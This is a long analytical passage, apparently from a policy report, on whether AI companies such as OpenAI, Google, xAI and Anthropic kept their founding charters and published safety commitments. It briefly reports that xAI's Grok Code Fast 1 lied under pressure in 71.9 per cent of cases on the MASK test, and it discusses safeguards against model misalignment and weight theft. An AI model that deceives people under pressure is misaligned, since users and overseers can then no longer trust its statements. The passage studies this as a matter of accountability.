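The term "AGI" was also in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, where a great deal of money depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the provision from beginning to end. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. OpenAI once said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", so investors could not exploit the most powerful systems for profit.

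OpenAI and Microsoft then had to decide what AGI was. The Charter's definition would have caused constant argument, since people disagree about which work is economically valuable and when a system outperforms humans at it. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition has little to do with general intelligence, but it is the kind of observable measure that Schelling recommended.

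In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a claim or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 both companies said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced a new deal under which Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

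Microsoft agreed to these changes, so the contract was amended by its own procedure. The public was not a party to the contract. Not For Private Gain called the loss of the non-profit's right to govern AGI "poignant", because OpenAI had originally presented its commercial subsidiary as a way to fund that goal.

The contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because Microsoft would then lose rights, whereas the Charter's stop-and-assist clause gave it a reason to insist that AGI was far away, because it would then not have to stop competing. Microsoft had lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so it obtained a numerical threshold for AGI and later a panel to verify any declaration, but nobody on the other side of the Charter could demand either.

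### Google's weapons pledge and DeepMind's conditions

Google was almost twenty years old when it published its AI Principles, so they are not strictly a founding charter, but they are worth comparing with OpenAI's because Google wrote them after it had already been tempted by a military contract. In early 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, such as weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

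Google's principles were tested within months. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. Google also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the work, so keeping to its principles may not have lost it the contract.

In February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. They wanted companies and governments to work together on AI that "supports national security". The new principles refer to international law and human rights but do not rule out weapons.

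Google's management wrote the principles and could always rewrite them. The staff had protected them, but by 2025 the staff had less power. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The staff's weaker position lowered the cost of escape, while growing demand for military AI, which competitors were meeting, raised G.

Hassabis's signature is striking because he and his co-founders had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 reportedly on condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. They were in a strong position to negotiate because Facebook was also bidding and Google wanted their researchers.

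Neither side published the terms, and Google never named the board's members. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2024 *Time* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations. Hassabis may have changed his mind about defence work, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine. Because the conditions were private, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke them, renegotiated them or interpreted them to allow the contracts. A private promise can still constrain a buyer if the seller enforces it, but the public cannot rely on it.

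### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

More recent founders have tended to put their promises into the legal form of the company. Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, which required it to pursue a positive effect on society as well as profit. By May 2024 xAI had given up that status, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. The company did not announce the change. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

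xAI seems to have used a lawful procedure, so this was an amendment. It shows how little a benefit corporation's status guarantees if one person controls the company. The status generally gives shareholders, rather than the public, the power to enforce the purpose, and a controlling shareholder has little reason to enforce it against himself.

Safe Superintelligence made a promise that is much easier to check. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". If the company started selling something else, anyone could see that it had broken the promise. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had not released anything.

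Keeping this promise has probably required little sacrifice so far, because investors have been willing to fund the wait. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change, either because superintelligence could take a long time or because there was value in people seeing powerful AI at work in the world. Both reasons are sensible, but they also describe the circumstances in which keeping the promise would first require much sacrifice.

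Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation since 2021, combines a broad purpose with a more elaborate structure. Its original certificate of incorporation committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Very few business decisions would clearly violate either wording.

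The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, is supposed to help enforce the purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that entitles them to elect some of the directors and, in time, a majority. In Levinson's terms, the trust is a guardian whose interests do not conflict with the rule it guards. But Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The protection therefore depends on how large that supermajority must be and who holds the shares.

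Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but did not credit it with resolving the underlying tension between investors and the mission. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. If the sale goes ahead, the trustees will appoint directors of a company whose shareholders have mostly never met the founders and may care mainly about the share price.

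In February 2026, Anthropic declined to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, according to Euronews. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agents to stop using its AI, Claude. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, which is relevant to whether outsiders should trust them. But it is weak evidence that the founding documents constrain them, because the purpose in the certificate does not mention the military, the founders were still in charge, and there is no public sign that the trust forced the decision.

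### How each promise fared

In the table, a promise counts as tested only if keeping it would have meant giving up something the organisation clearly wanted. The table lists no outcome for promises worded too vaguely to tell a breach from compliance.

| Promise | Tested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: no need to generate a financial return | Yes | Reinterpreted in 2019, superseded in the 2024 tax return |
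| OpenAI, 2015: encourage publication | Yes | Superseded by the Charter, which expected less publishing |
| Charter: benefit all, avoid harm and undue concentration of power | Yes | Wording too loose |
| Charter: minimize conflicts of interest | Yes | Wording too loose, though the conflicts are large |
| Charter: primary duty to humanity | Yes | Superseded in 2025 by a duty limited to safety and security |
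| Charter: do the research needed to make AGI safe | Yes | Wording too loose |
| Charter: stop competing and assist | Never clearly | Partly superseded in 2026, but not withdrawn |
| Charter: stay at the cutting edge | Never | None, since the promise matched OpenAI's commercial interest |
| Charter: publish less only for safety and security | Yes | Reinterpreted by 2023 to allow for competition |
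| OpenAI: reserve AGI for the non-profit to govern | Yes | Superseded in 2025 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: AGI ends Microsoft's rights | Never triggered | Amended by agreement, then dropped in 2026 |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Yes | Possibly kept at a cost in 2018, superseded in 2025 |
| DeepMind, 2014: no military use, an ethics board | Apparently | Unknown, because the terms are private |
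| xAI, 2023: benefit corporation status | Unclear | Amended by May 2024, without an announcement |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024: one product | Not seriously by late 2025 | None yet |
| Anthropic, 2021: public benefit purpose | Yes | Wording amended, and too loose to show a breach |
| Anthropic: trustees elect directors | Never in public | None yet |

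## Who has tried to enforce an AI developer's charter, and with what result?

OpenAI's Charter names nobody to enforce it. Since 2023, OpenAI's directors, some former employees, one of its first donors and the attorneys general of two states have tried to hold the company to its founding promises. They mostly relied on powers and laws outside the Charter, such as the right to dismiss a chief executive and charity law.

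### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On paper, OpenAI's directors had the most power to enforce its Charter. In 2023 they governed both the non-profit and its for-profit subsidiary, and they did not answer to shareholders. When OpenAI created the subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", according to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025).

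On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job. Within three days most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

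Protests in open-source projects tended to work when the protesters controlled something that the leaders could not replace. OpenAI's staff were in that position, because the directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days but could not have found another 700 researchers and engineers. Leaving for Microsoft would also have been much easier than founding Anthropic was, because Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres that ran it. The staff's threat to leave was probably the closest anyone has come to forking a leading AI developer.

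The directors had no comparable threat. According to the staff letter, they had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The Charter partly supports this remark, since it says OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. But destroying OpenAI in November 2023 would have sent most of its staff to Microsoft, which had not made the Charter's promises, so it is hard to see how that would have served the mission.

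The least flattering explanation of the staff's behaviour is that they wanted to protect the money they expected from selling their shares. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. On this account, employees had agreed to put the Charter ahead of their shares but put their shares first when the two conflicted.

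Another explanation is that the staff were not rejecting the mission. The directors never told them which promise Altman had broken, if any, and an employee who cared a great deal about the mission could reasonably have thought that keeping OpenAI together served it better than an unexplained dismissal. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, regretted it and signed the staff letter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events blamed a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

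In 2024, when Altman had been back for six months, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dismissal did concern the mission, because directors can't supervise a company on humanity's behalf if its chief executive misleads them.

The directors probably lost a lot of support by staying silent. When Debian's release manager, Anthony Towns, held up a release in 2004, he could cite the exact words he thought prevented it. OpenAI's directors asked people to trust their judgement, so no employee had to choose between Altman and a particular clause of the Charter. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of what the staff thought of the Charter. It is more relevant to Levinson's question of why powerful people obey a rule's guardians, since the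 directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman and he was still back within a week.

### What former employees could do

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They submitted an amicus brief, which offers a court information or arguments from people who are not parties to the case. They said that OpenAI had used the Charter to recruit them and that staff had taken it as binding.

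Their brief is useful evidence that people relied on the Charter. A company that attracts researchers with a promise has already benefited, even if it later breaks that promise, and the researchers may have turned down other jobs to join. But former employees cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to work, and filing an amicus brief does not entitle them to any remedy.

Other critics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They wanted to stop a plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the non-profit would keep some shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

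Not For Private Gain's open letter, signed by legal experts, non-profits and former employees, made the most detailed case. It pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one means to that end. It argued that control over a leading AI company would serve this purpose better than any sum of money, so the directors could not properly exchange that control for shares. The letter also quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed non-profit control, capped profits and a majority of independent directors among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked why these had become obstacles a year later.

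A separate group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* took a harder line than most, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. These groups had no power to block the plan themselves, so they had to persuade officials who did.

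### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He left its board in 2018, started the rival company xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in August 2024.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the law can treat the recipient as a trustee who must use the money for that purpose. A trustee who uses it for private profit breaches the trust. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept benefits they had no fair right to.

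Before the court could consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, Musk had to show that he had attached terms to his gifts and that he had the right to sue. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given the money without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). His right to sue was in question because the attorney general usually enforces a charity's purposes. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that Musk argued a statute gave him this right because OpenAI had solicited his donations and then misused them.

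The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about a private journal entry in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI himself and had stopped funding it when they refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyers also used Altman's 2023 dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted him.

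Musk's damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, and Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also sought Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. They answered only the first question on their form, finding that he had not sued in time (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Local News Matters reported that the hearing on damages, which was already under way, went no further.

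Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the claim was late if it had arisen, and he had reason to know of it, before 5 August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that investment had led OpenAI to remove the cap on investors' profits.

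William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the verdict "substantive" rather than technical, arguing that it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's timeline but did not need to decide why he had waited. No one ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

Time limits on lawsuits make it especially hard to enforce a founding promise that an organisation abandons gradually. A donor who sued OpenAI in 2019 would have heard that the non-profit was still in control and that investors' profits were capped, while one who waited until those safeguards weakened might hear that the breach began in 2019 and the claim was too late. Musk faced versions of both objections. When he asked the judge in early 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, she called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch.

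Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and she had twice left the question of timing to the jury because it depended on disputed facts. The May verdict appears to stand. On 26 November 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng still described it as a defeat for Musk and mentioned no appeal in a preview of the two sides' next trial, an antitrust case due in Texas in March 2027.

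### The attorneys general get a better deal

Attorneys general don't have to prove that they gave a charity money or that it harmed them personally. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that the non-profit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state.

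Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024. *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, published by Mealey's, reports that she told the court in Musk's lawsuit about the review. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, declined to join the lawsuit but examined the restructuring himself.

They had leverage because OpenAI could not safely restructure if either of them might go to court to stop it. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its promised investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not done by the end of 2025. Approaching deadlines at Debian had favoured people who wanted to relax the rules, but this one helped the enforcers because OpenAI would bear most of the cost of a delay.

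On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to remove the business from the non-profit's control. It said it had listened to civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general, and Jennings's office later credited their "engagement and prompting". The open letters and Musk's lawsuit may have contributed, but OpenAI needed the attorneys general's cooperation more than anyone else's.

The restructuring went ahead that October on conditions. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would appoint, and could remove, the directors of the new public benefit corporation (PBC). On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's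 board. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its mission, meet Bonta's office regularly, and pay for outside experts to help him review major transactions.

### Checking the comparison table

After the restructuring, Not For Private Gain published a table comparing OpenAI's new structure with its earlier one and with its December 2024 plan. Six of the table's eight rows concern control, and the memorandum supports most of them.

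| Safeguard | Not For Private Gain's assessment of the outcome | What California's memorandum provides |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no | The same |
| Non-profit control | Yes for safety and security, plus power over who sits on the PBC's board | The same, though the power over directors lasts only while the non-profit keeps a special class of shares |
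| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | Meetings, 21 days' notice of certain changes, and a named court for disputes |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent |
| Non-profit governs AGI | No | No such right |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes, along with the rest of the Charter | The PBC "will publish" the Charter, but the memorandum never mentions the clause |

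The other two rows cover the non-profit's financial stake and its philanthropy, for which the memorandum gives no figures.

The "yes" for stop-and-assist is too generous, at least for California, because publishing a promise is different from undertaking to keep it. The memorandum calls the Charter a description of the PBC's principles, but it attaches no copy and gives only the address of a web page that OpenAI controls. Delaware's wording supports the coalition's reading better, but a company could use a set of principles without treating every sentence as a binding instruction.

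Some of the control is also weaker than it looks. Not For Private Gain observed that the same people, with one exception, sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. If they mainly want the business to succeed, the non-profit board's power to dismiss the PBC's directors achieves very little. The PBC's other shareholders can also remove up to a third of its board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. And the non-profit will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked what else would protect the non-profit's independence.

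### Who could sue over the stop-and-assist clause?

The only parties to the California memorandum are the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the non-profit, and either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The PBC did not sign as a party. If a rival met the Charter's conditions and OpenAI kept competing, the attorney general would therefore have to argue that the non-profit had failed to make the company it controls behave as the non-profit had said it would.

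The attorney general would have a hard case to make if he relied on the Charter alone, because OpenAI could show that it had published the document. He might do better by combining it with the rule on safety, since the Charter presents stop-and-assist as a safety measure. If a court accepted that a decision to keep competing was a safety issue, the PBC's directors would have to make it without considering profit. But they could still conclude in good faith that the mission required them to continue, for instance because they distrusted the rival.

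The settlement with California leaves the clause out of the PBC's certificate of incorporation and sets no penalty for ignoring the Charter. Under the KDE Free Qt agreement, by contrast, KDE's representatives can release the code if Qt's owner breaks its promise.

Rivals, employees and members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, and its terms "apply only to the Parties". It would therefore be difficult for them to argue, as the Software Freedom Conservancy did about the GPL, that the parties meant to benefit outsiders and so gave them a right to sue. The parties can also end the agreement by mutual written consent, as Schelling's house buyer and his third party could end their bet. An elected official is probably harder to buy off than Schelling's third party, but a future attorney general may care less about OpenAI's Charter than Bonta did.

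Outside safety and security, OpenAI's mission depends mainly on the law of public benefit corporations (PBCs), which is weaker still. If the directors of a Delaware PBC fail to balance its public purpose against other interests, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue. In a letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain called the duty "toothless in practice" because there was no reported case of a shareholder enforcing a PBC's purpose in the decade or so since Delaware passed the law.

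The threshold for a private company is 2 per cent of the shares, or $16 billion at a valuation of $800 billion, which excludes nearly everyone who might want to sue on humanity's behalf. The non-profit and Microsoft both own enough, but the non-profit's directors would have to approve a lawsuit largely against themselves, and Microsoft has little reason to demand less profit. If OpenAI's shares were listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth would be enough. A campaign group could then afford to sue, but the listing would also bring in many shareholders who wanted higher returns. The group would still face a difficult case, because judges give directors a lot of freedom in balancing competing interests.

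### Which lever changed what OpenAI did?

Only the attorneys general obtained a lasting change in OpenAI's conduct that probably would not have happened without them. OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which is good evidence of what it would otherwise have done, would have removed the business from the non-profit's control. Instead, OpenAI restructured with the non-profit still in control. The attorneys general also secured a continuing right to information and kept the safety committee inside the non-profit.

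They did not restore everything OpenAI had promised in 2019. The profit caps and the non-profit's right to govern AGI disappeared. Not For Private Gain considered the result much better than the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The companies that returned to open source under a less generous licence had reached a similar compromise.

The concession on the Charter has so far mainly changed what OpenAI says. The company has to keep the document on its website, where people can quote it, but there is no public sign that this has changed any decision about whether to compete.

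The OpenAI board removed Altman as chief executive, but he returned five days later. The dismissal had a longer effect on the board, because most of the directors who had been willing to dismiss him left, and their successors knew what had happened to them. Musk's lawsuit won no remedy, but it made private documents public, including Brockman's journal. There is now better evidence of how seriously the founders took their promises, although no court has ruled on it.

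The officials' bargaining position was also strongest before they agreed not to object. California can still sue over the memorandum, and Jennings has said she is willing to go to court, but they would now have to challenge a company that is already operating under its new structure, whereas in 2025 they only had to withhold their agreement. OpenAI would have to give California three weeks' notice before changing the PBC's mission or selling control of it, which would restore some of the officials' leverage, but it can weaken the Charter without notice.

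## Do AI developers keep the specific safety commitments they publish?

OpenAI's Charter is hard to enforce partly because so much of it depends on judgement. Since 2023, AI developers have also published narrower safety commitments, such as promises to test their models for particular dangers or to stop training a model that passes a stated threshold. Outsiders should find it easier to tell whether a company has kept these commitments, but most of them are in documents that the company's own leaders can rewrite.

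### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included "red-teaming" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous flaws, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done that part of what it promised. The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On the three indicators for protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent,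 and 11 companies scored nothing.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. A company that lets only 20 people handle its model weights and watches them closely would score zero for weight security if it told nobody about these controls. Another company could get full marks by publishing a description of similar controls that its staff often ignore. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed account of their controls could help attackers. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything.

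Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem but thought it fair to judge public promises by public evidence. Their scores are a reasonable measure of how much an outsider can check. Schelling thought any pledge of reputation depended on outsiders being able to check whether it was kept.

A high score does not show that a promise constrained a company, because the company may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Four months later, it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they were doing anything they would not have done anyway.

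### From Seoul to the AI Safety Index

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, each promising to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards or pauses follow. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

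Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites an international scientific report that counted 12 companies publishing or updating safety frameworks in 2025. This count doesn't give an exact compliance rate, because some of the 12 may not have signed in Seoul, and it would miss a signatory that published in 2024 and changed nothing afterwards. The count also includes thin frameworks. xAI's first, in February 2025, was a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the company published a fuller version six months after the deadline.

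That fuller version included an unusually checkable rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, replied that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

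Because xAI had committed to a numerical limit, anyone could see that it needed an exception, but nobody outside the company could make it withdraw the model. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Outsiders can't tell whether the limit led xAI to build a more honest model or only one that passed this test.

Other companies loosened the promises themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger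 thresholds.

The grades partly reflect the reviewers' opinions, and several reviewers were already prominent critics of the industry. Mistral complained that the index penalises developers who publish their weights. The finding about pauses depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the companies' old and new documents.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and Anthropic committed to having stronger safeguards in place at each level. The table shows how Anthropic described its duty to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

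| Version | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To carry out its own safety plans whatever rivals do, but to follow stricter recommendations only if it is confident that rivals are following them too |

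The 2023 wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and the 2025 wording paraphrases the summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, before building a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, a developer would probably need controls that even its chief executive could not easily bypass. Anthropic hopes to promote these measures by example and by lobbying, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

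Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, so a lone pause could leave the world less safe. If the most careful developer stopped while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

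The argument may be correct, but it depends on facts that nobody knows. Rivals might slow down once a strong competitor had stopped, and a pause that was damaging to the company might persuade governments to act. Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023, when it already had powerful rivals. If Anthropic has to pause only when its rivals do too, its promise applies mainly when it would lose the least by pausing.

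Gallagher quotes a different reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

Karnofsky's concern is serious and resembles the case against an overly rigid charter. A company that has strong reasons not to find a dangerous capability may stop looking hard for it, so a looser promise with honest testing could be safer than a strict promise with biased testing. Anthropic could instead have kept the strict promise and let outsiders do the testing. The new policy moves partway toward outside scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which it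 aims to have independent experts review. Anthropic will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress, though it calls them "not hard commitments". Outsiders can easily check whether a report appears on time, but Anthropic could publish an alarming report and continue training.

Many people had understood the original policy as a stronger commitment. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

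Anthropic's board could change the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither the public nor the employees who had vouched for the policy had a vote. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Debian's leaders would have needed three-quarters of the votes cast to make a similar change to their founding promise.

The February change belongs to the outcome, among the six, in which a promise is amended by its own procedure. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, so the change did not breach it, although some employees seem to have made stronger promises than the policy contained. The change is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can satisfy the Seoul promise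 by raising them.

The old policy had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous answers, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Such safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless questions. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders.

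### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Under the second version (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025), the company tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development. Until it has specified safeguards adequate for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

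OpenAI's framework also covers the problem that Anthropic raised ten months later. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

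These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's explanation of why it can't act alone. They would at least make a retreat visible, but they might not keep it small. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The judgement about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI would make that judgement itself. A group of its staff advises on safeguards, its leaders make the final decisions, and a committee of its board oversees them.

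### A dispute over one row of a table

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself, rather than a malicious user, would cause harm.

OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did not find the wording ambiguous.

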